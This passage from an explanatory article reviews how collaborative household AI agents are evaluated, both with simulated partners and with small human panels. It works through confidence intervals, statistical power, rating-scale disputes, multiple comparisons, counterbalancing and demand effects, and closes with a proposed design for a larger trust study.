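The robot completed 52% to 61% of the sub-tasks in every condition, but the simulated human usually finished last. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and no shared information, the human made 36% of its decisions after the robot had finished, while the robot made 27% of its decisions after the human had finished. When the agents could see each other's actions and share what they knew about objects, these figures fell to 21% and 15%.

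The researchers suggest that this happened partly because only the human could clean, fill or switch on objects. The robot might carry three cups to the sink and stop, leaving the human to wash them. They warn that a busy robot could leave a person with the last and hardest part of the work. The figures support the claim that the person is left with the last part, but the study did not measure how hard each job was. The simulated human also could not complain or call the robot back, as a real person might.

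The same problem could arise in C-WAH, although both characters have the same abilities there. Suppose Bob delivers three of five objects by step 35 and then stands still while the participant searches for the other two until step 60. He made 60% of the deliveries, but she worked alone for 25 steps.

### Simulation as a filter

Simulation is most useful for deciding which agents to test with people. CollabBench's simulated runs showed that training an agent only for speed made it stop communicating, and the researchers could then take three informative versions to a panel of 15. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

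But a poor simulated partner can still pass a filter. In the PCE study, extra messages slowed teams that included a person far more than they slowed pairs of agents. A simulated player that never loses track of what it was doing probably wouldn't show much of that slowdown either.

A filter can also reject a good partner. Puig and colleagues compared two simulated robots, one trained to tidy up with a single simulated partner and the other with several. With unfamiliar simulated partners, the first robot's teams completed 51% of the tasks and the second's about 72%. When 30 people worked with the robots instead, they adapted to both and completed every task. They took slightly fewer steps with the first robot (937 compared with 1,015), but the difference was not significant.

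If researchers had filtered agents by success rate, they would have dropped the first robot before anyone tried it. To guard against this, they can include an agent that did badly in simulation when they test with people, and see whether people also find it a poor partner.

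## What eight or twelve participants can show

Simulated partners can help researchers choose which agents to test, but only people can report what it is like to work with one. The panels are usually small, as in these five studies of language-model agents:

| Agent | People | Conditions | Backbone model | Measures | Statistical test | Spread | Order of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
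| CoELA | 8 | 4, including working alone | GPT-4 | Steps, three ratings | T-test on trust | Not given for trust | Not reported |
| CoTS | 8 | 2 | GPT-4 | Steps, three ratings | None reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| REVECA | 12 | 4 | GPT-4o mini | Four ratings | Paired t-tests | Standard errors for each agent | Not reported |
| PCE | 12 | 3 | GPT-4o mini | Steps, four ratings | Wilcoxon signed-rank tests | Standard errors for the ratings | Not reported |
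| Robot arm with goal inference | 5 | 3 | GPT-5.4 nano | Steps, multi-item trust scale | None reported | Individual trust scores plotted | Random |

Some other panels were slightly larger. Fifteen people tried the agents trained for CollabBench, and 16 played the cooking game.

OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so the ratings of the first four agents in the table apply to outdated models. GPT-5.4 nano is newer but small, and *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* used it to limit delays and costs. A newer model could change the differences between agents as well as their scores. If every agent stopped making obvious mistakes, people might find it harder to tell a clever planning method from a simple one.

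### How uncertain a difference is

Suppose each participant rates two agents once. Subtracting one rating from the other gives one difference per person, and the average of these differences estimates how much people prefer one agent. The 95% confidence interval extends this far on each side of the average:

*t* × *s* / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of people and *s* is the standard deviation of their differences. The multiplier *t* is larger for small panels, because a few people give only a rough estimate of *s*. If *s* is 1 point, the results are:

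8 people: 2.365 × 1 / √8 ≈ 0.84

12 people: 2.201 × 1 / √12 ≈ 0.64

A standard deviation of 1 point is an assumption. It means roughly two thirds of participants have a difference within 1 point of the average.

In the CoTS study, eight people rated CoTS 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than CoELA on average. If the differences between each person's two ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 1.2 points for trust and from −0.1 to 1.5 for helpfulness. People in general might therefore rate CoTS much higher than CoELA or slightly lower. Even the interval for helpfulness, which had the largest gap, would exclude zero only if the standard deviation were below 0.84 points.

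The calculation also assumes that every participant rated both agents, but *Collaborative Tree Search for Enhancing Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* does not say whether they did. If four people had rated CoTS and four others had rated CoELA, and the ratings in each group had a standard deviation of 1, the interval would be ±1.7 points.

By contrast, the 1.6-point gap in trust between CoELA and its silent version would have an interval of 0.8 to 2.4, comfortably above zero.

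Readers cannot calculate these intervals from the published charts. Seo and colleagues plot a standard error for each version of PCE, but the uncertainty in a difference also depends on whether the same people gave high ratings to both versions. If two versions each have a standard error of 0.3, the standard error of the difference is 0.42 when the two sets of ratings are uncorrelated and 0.19 when their correlation is 0.8.

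### Why significant results tend to be too large

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a real one exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. The table shows what panels of different sizes can achieve with a paired t-test, again assuming a standard deviation of 1 point:

| People | 95% interval | Real difference needed for 80% power | Chance of detecting a real difference of 0.5 | Average estimate of that difference when it is significant |
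|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±0.84 | 1.2 | 23% | 0.9 |
| 12 | ±0.64 | 0.9 | 35% | 0.8 |
| 34 | ±0.35 | 0.5 | 81% | 0.6 |

The last column shows that significant results from small panels overstate the real difference. With eight people, an estimate usually has to reach about 0.84 points to be significant, so a panel that correctly estimates a real difference of 0.5 will get a non-significant result. The panels with significant results are mostly those whose members happened to prefer the agent unusually strongly, so their estimates average 0.9, nearly twice the real difference.

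This matters most when researchers highlight a result because it is significant. The 1.6-point gap in trust is the only difference that Zhang and colleagues report testing. A repeat of the study would probably find a smaller gap, though it could still be large.

Small differences in steps are even harder to detect, because a lucky guess about where to search can save 20 steps. In the PCE study, people took 3.25 more steps when the agent could not send messages. If the differences between a participant's two runs had a standard deviation of 20 steps, the interval for 12 people would be about ±13 steps. Detecting a real difference of 3.25 steps with 80% power would take about 300 people.

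### The dispute over averaging ratings

These calculations treat ratings as ordinary numbers. Some statisticians reject this practice because ratings put answers in order, but the distance between them may vary. Moving from a 6 to a 7 for trust may take a much bigger change of opinion than moving from a 4 to a 5.

Which agent ranks first can depend on how much more trust a 7 represents than a 6. Suppose two people give Agent A a 7 and a 3, and Agent B a 6 and a 5. Agent B has the higher average, 5.5 compared with 5. But if the difference in trust between a 6 and a 7 is so large that the 7 should count as 9, Agent A's average becomes 6 and it ranks first.

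*Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) examined 110 papers from the main conference on human-robot interaction. Only three both designed and tested their rating scales properly. The researchers say this does not refute the papers' conclusions, and they admit to making such mistakes in their own work.

Schrum and colleagues advise against running statistical tests on single items. For reporting a single item, they prefer the median and range to the average. They are more comfortable with t-tests on multi-item scales, because adding up several answers gives scores that behave more like ordinary measurements. All four household studies in the table tested or averaged single items, so they fall short of this standard.

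The evidence on t-tests is mixed. Schrum and colleagues cite a simulation in which t-tests on single items gave more false positives than the Wilcoxon signed-rank test in samples of 5 to 15, a range that includes the panels here. Other work they review found that t-tests on single items work well if the ratings are fairly symmetrical. Rank-based tests such as the Wilcoxon are the more cautious choice, but *Appraisal of Statistical Practices in HRI* (2016) notes that they are less sensitive to real differences.

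Seo and colleagues chose the safer signed-rank test for PCE, but it does not avoid the dispute entirely. It ranks the sizes of people's differences, so it treats a move from 6 to 7 as equal to a move from 3 to 4. A simpler check is to count how many people preferred each agent. If there are no ties, a significant result requires at least ten of 12 people, or all of eight, to prefer the same agent.

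Averages are still a useful summary if the individual ratings appear next to them. An agent rated 5 by all eight participants has almost the same average as one rated 7 by five participants and 2 by the other three, but the second agent badly disappointed three people.

### Several tests at once

A significance threshold of 0.05 accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. Seo and colleagues compared normal PCE with two other versions on four questions, which makes eight tests. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

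1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

Four of the eight differences were significant, but the tests are not independent, because they use the same 12 people and the same ratings of normal PCE. A few participants who happened to rate normal PCE highly on everything could produce several false alarms together. The chance of four or more false alarms is therefore higher than it would be with independent tests, where it is about 1 in 2,700.

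A Bonferroni correction for eight tests would lower the threshold for each to 0.05 / 8 ≈ 0.006. Seo and colleagues mark differences only as p < 0.05, so readers cannot tell which would remain significant.

Schrum and colleagues looked at conference papers that needed a correction for multiple comparisons but did not use one. They found that an average of 40% of the reported results were no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction. They also describe a study that deliberately compared star signs on more than 200 diagnoses. It found that people born under Leo were more likely to be in hospital with gastrointestinal bleeding, and those born under Sagittarius with a broken upper arm.

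The Bonferroni correction sets a stricter threshold, which makes real differences easier to miss, and many already go undetected in small panels. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing one or two main comparisons before the study starts.

### Scores near the top of the scale

CoTS averaged 6.4 out of 7 for trust. If eight people each gave one rating, the total was 51 out of a possible 56, and at least three of them must have given a 7. A participant who gives CoELA a 7 has no higher rating left for an agent she likes better. This ceiling effect can hide a real difference between two good agents.

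Ratings near the top of the scale also make the usual statistics less suitable. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval around CoTS's average would extend to 7.2, above the scale's maximum of 7. Ratings that pile up at 7 are also skewed, and Schrum and colleagues recommend checking for skew before using a t-test on a single item.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using harder tasks or by asking participants which agent they would rather work with again. Someone who gave both agents a 7 can still answer that question.

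### Practice and order

Varying the order of the conditions evenly across participants is called counterbalancing. Three conditions have six possible orders, and a panel of 12 can have two people in each. Four conditions have 24 orders, which is too many for 12 people, but these four are enough:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
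| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In a balanced Latin square, each condition appears once in every position and directly follows every other condition exactly once. In the REVECA study, three of the 12 participants could have followed each of the four orders. The silent agent, for example, would then have come straight after each of the other agents equally often, including the one that always asked questions.

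The robot-arm pilot put the conditions in random order, which is better than a fixed order but does not guarantee balance with only five people. If the researchers drew each person's order separately, there was a 63% chance that one of the three conditions would come last for at least three of the five.

### Young participants who can guess the favourite

Participants in the REVECA and PCE panels were in their twenties on average, the robot-arm pilot recruited graduate students aged 25 to 30, and CoELA's participants came from the researchers' social network. These are convenience samples, made up of people the researchers could easily reach.

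The problem is common. *Not Only WEIRD but “Uncanny”?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed 827 studies from the same conference as Schrum and colleagues and found that participants tended to come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that papers often left out details such as disability or ethnicity. The PCE researchers work in South Korea, so their panel may not be Western, but a young panel still cannot represent everyone who might use a household assistant.

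An older person might read messages more slowly, or value regular updates that a student finds annoying. A confidence interval does not account for such differences, because it describes only how much results would vary among similar panels. Recruiting 100 more students would narrow the interval but provide no more information about people in their seventies.

As in the CoELA study, participants may also guess which agent the researchers built and rate it generously (a demand effect). The PCE study made guessing fairly easy, because one version never spoke, one spoke before every action and one spoke only sometimes.

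Even a little politeness could matter. Suppose people add half a point to the agent they think belongs to the researchers, and three quarters of them guess correctly between two agents. The average difference then shifts by:

0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25 points

A shift of this size would account for more than half of CoTS's 0.4-point lead in trust, and it would be just as large with 1,000 participants. Researchers can help reduce it by giving the agents neutral names and using an experimenter who does not know which agent is running. They can also ask participants at the end which agent they thought was new, and check whether the result depends on the answer.

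### Scores from different panels

Step counts from the different studies can't be compared directly. People needed 43 steps with CoTS and 72 with PCE, but the two studies used different backbone models and gave people different roles, and the participants may have done different tasks. When Seo and colleagues ran both agents in pairs on the same model, PCE was faster with all three models they tried.

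Ratings are also hard to compare. Assuming ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the averages from two panels of eight could differ by about a point through chance alone, even if both panels answered the same question about the same agent. CoELA's average trust ratings, 6.3 in its own study and 6.0 in the CoTS study, differ by much less than that.

People also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire suggests. Schrum and colleagues describe a study in which 60% of participants agreed with a statement, and 60% also agreed when the researchers reworded it to mean the opposite. All four PCE questions, such as whether the agent was helpful, invite a favourable answer. An average above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people liked an agent. This tendency distorts comparisons within a panel less, because it raises the ratings of every version.

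If every study included the same well-known agent, researchers could compare how far each new agent was ahead of it, instead of directly comparing scores from different panels.

### What small panels do well

A within-subject design makes a small panel more precise than its size suggests. If ratings of two agents have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5, 12 people who rate both agents give about the same precision as 48 people split into two equal groups that each rate one agent. The advantage grows as the correlation rises.

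Small panels can also detect large effects. Making PCE send a message before every action added 42 steps on average. Even if the number of added steps varied across participants with a standard deviation of 40, the 95% interval would run from about 16 to 67 extra steps, so a designer could reject that version without a larger study.

Four of the five participants in the robot-arm pilot gave up on the robot trained by reinforcement learning. With so few participants, the 95% interval for the share of similar people who would give up runs from 28% to over 99%, but even 28% would be unacceptable in a product.

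Interviews and observation are especially useful for finding faults. If a problem affects one person in five, the chance that at least one participant runs into it is 83% with eight people and 93% with 12. REVECA's participants mentioned that CoELA often reported its status when they had asked it a question, a fault that a step count would not reveal. Small studies are less useful for ruling faults out, because a problem that none of 12 participants has could still affect up to about 22% of users.

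A study of eight or twelve people is therefore a good way to find serious problems and decide what to test next. A sample this small is poorly suited to ranking two competent agents, which is what the CoTS study used it for.

### A plan for a better study

Here is how researchers could test whether PCE chooses good moments to speak. The study would compare three versions of the agent:

- Normal PCE.
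- PCE with the same number of messages, sent at random moments.
- PCE without messages.

The main outcome would be trust. The researchers would publish their analysis plan for this outcome in advance. They would compare normal PCE with each of the other two versions, using a significance threshold of 0.025 for each comparison because there are two.

Suppose the smallest difference worth detecting is half a point, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point across people. A panel of 42 people then gives each comparison about 82% power. If the standard deviation is 1.25 instead, power drops to about 61%. A pilot with 12 people would help only a little, because if it found a standard deviation of 1, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.7. The researchers should recruit more people if they can afford to.

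At least a third of the panel should be over 60. Fourteen older participants would be too few for a precise estimate for that group, since the margin of error would be about ±0.6 points, but they would be enough to reveal a very different reaction to the messages.

After practising alone, each participant would do six of the ten C-WAH tasks, two with each version. Seven people would follow each of the six possible orders of the three versions. The researchers would rotate the tasks so each one appears about equally often with each version. The study would have 252 trials, about three times as many as the CoELA study. If a trial takes eight minutes, each person would spend about 48 minutes on the tasks.

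Participants would fill in a published trust scale after their second trial with each version. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items and no more than 40. They name the Trust Perception Scale as an example of a validated scale, but the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale suits a simulated character better. At two to three seconds per item, it would take about half a minute each time. At the end, participants would rank the three versions and explain their ranking in an interview.

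**Analysis.** For trust, each person would contribute one difference to each comparison, so nobody's opinion would count twice. Steps need a different method because each person has two runs per version and the tasks vary in difficulty. A mixed model can separate these influences:

steps = overall average + version + task + position in the order + person + remaining variation

The term for position accounts for practice, and the term for each person accounts for her usual speed. The model should also let the effect of the version vary from person to person. Otherwise two runs by one person who hates interruptions would count as runs by two such people. The researchers would report unfinished runs separately.

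Two comparisons, each tested at 0.025, call for 97.5% intervals, which would extend about 0.36 points on each side of the estimate. Suppose trust in normal PCE is 0.6 points higher than in the silent version, with an interval of 0.2 to 1.0, and 0.1 points higher than in the version with random timing, with an interval of −0.3 to 0.5. The messages would clearly increase trust, and choosing when to send them would probably add no more than half a point. Reporting the second result only as "not significant" would omit this upper limit.

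The researchers would then release every rating, step count and message, along with the order of the conditions and each participant's anonymous number. The trust answers would fill only 1,512 spreadsheet cells (42 people × 3 versions × 12 items). The researchers should also publish the prompts and the exact version of the backbone model, as Seo and colleagues did for PCE. If they used a model that anyone can download, such as GPT-OSS:20B, another team could repeat the study with different participants even after the commercial models of the time are no longer available.
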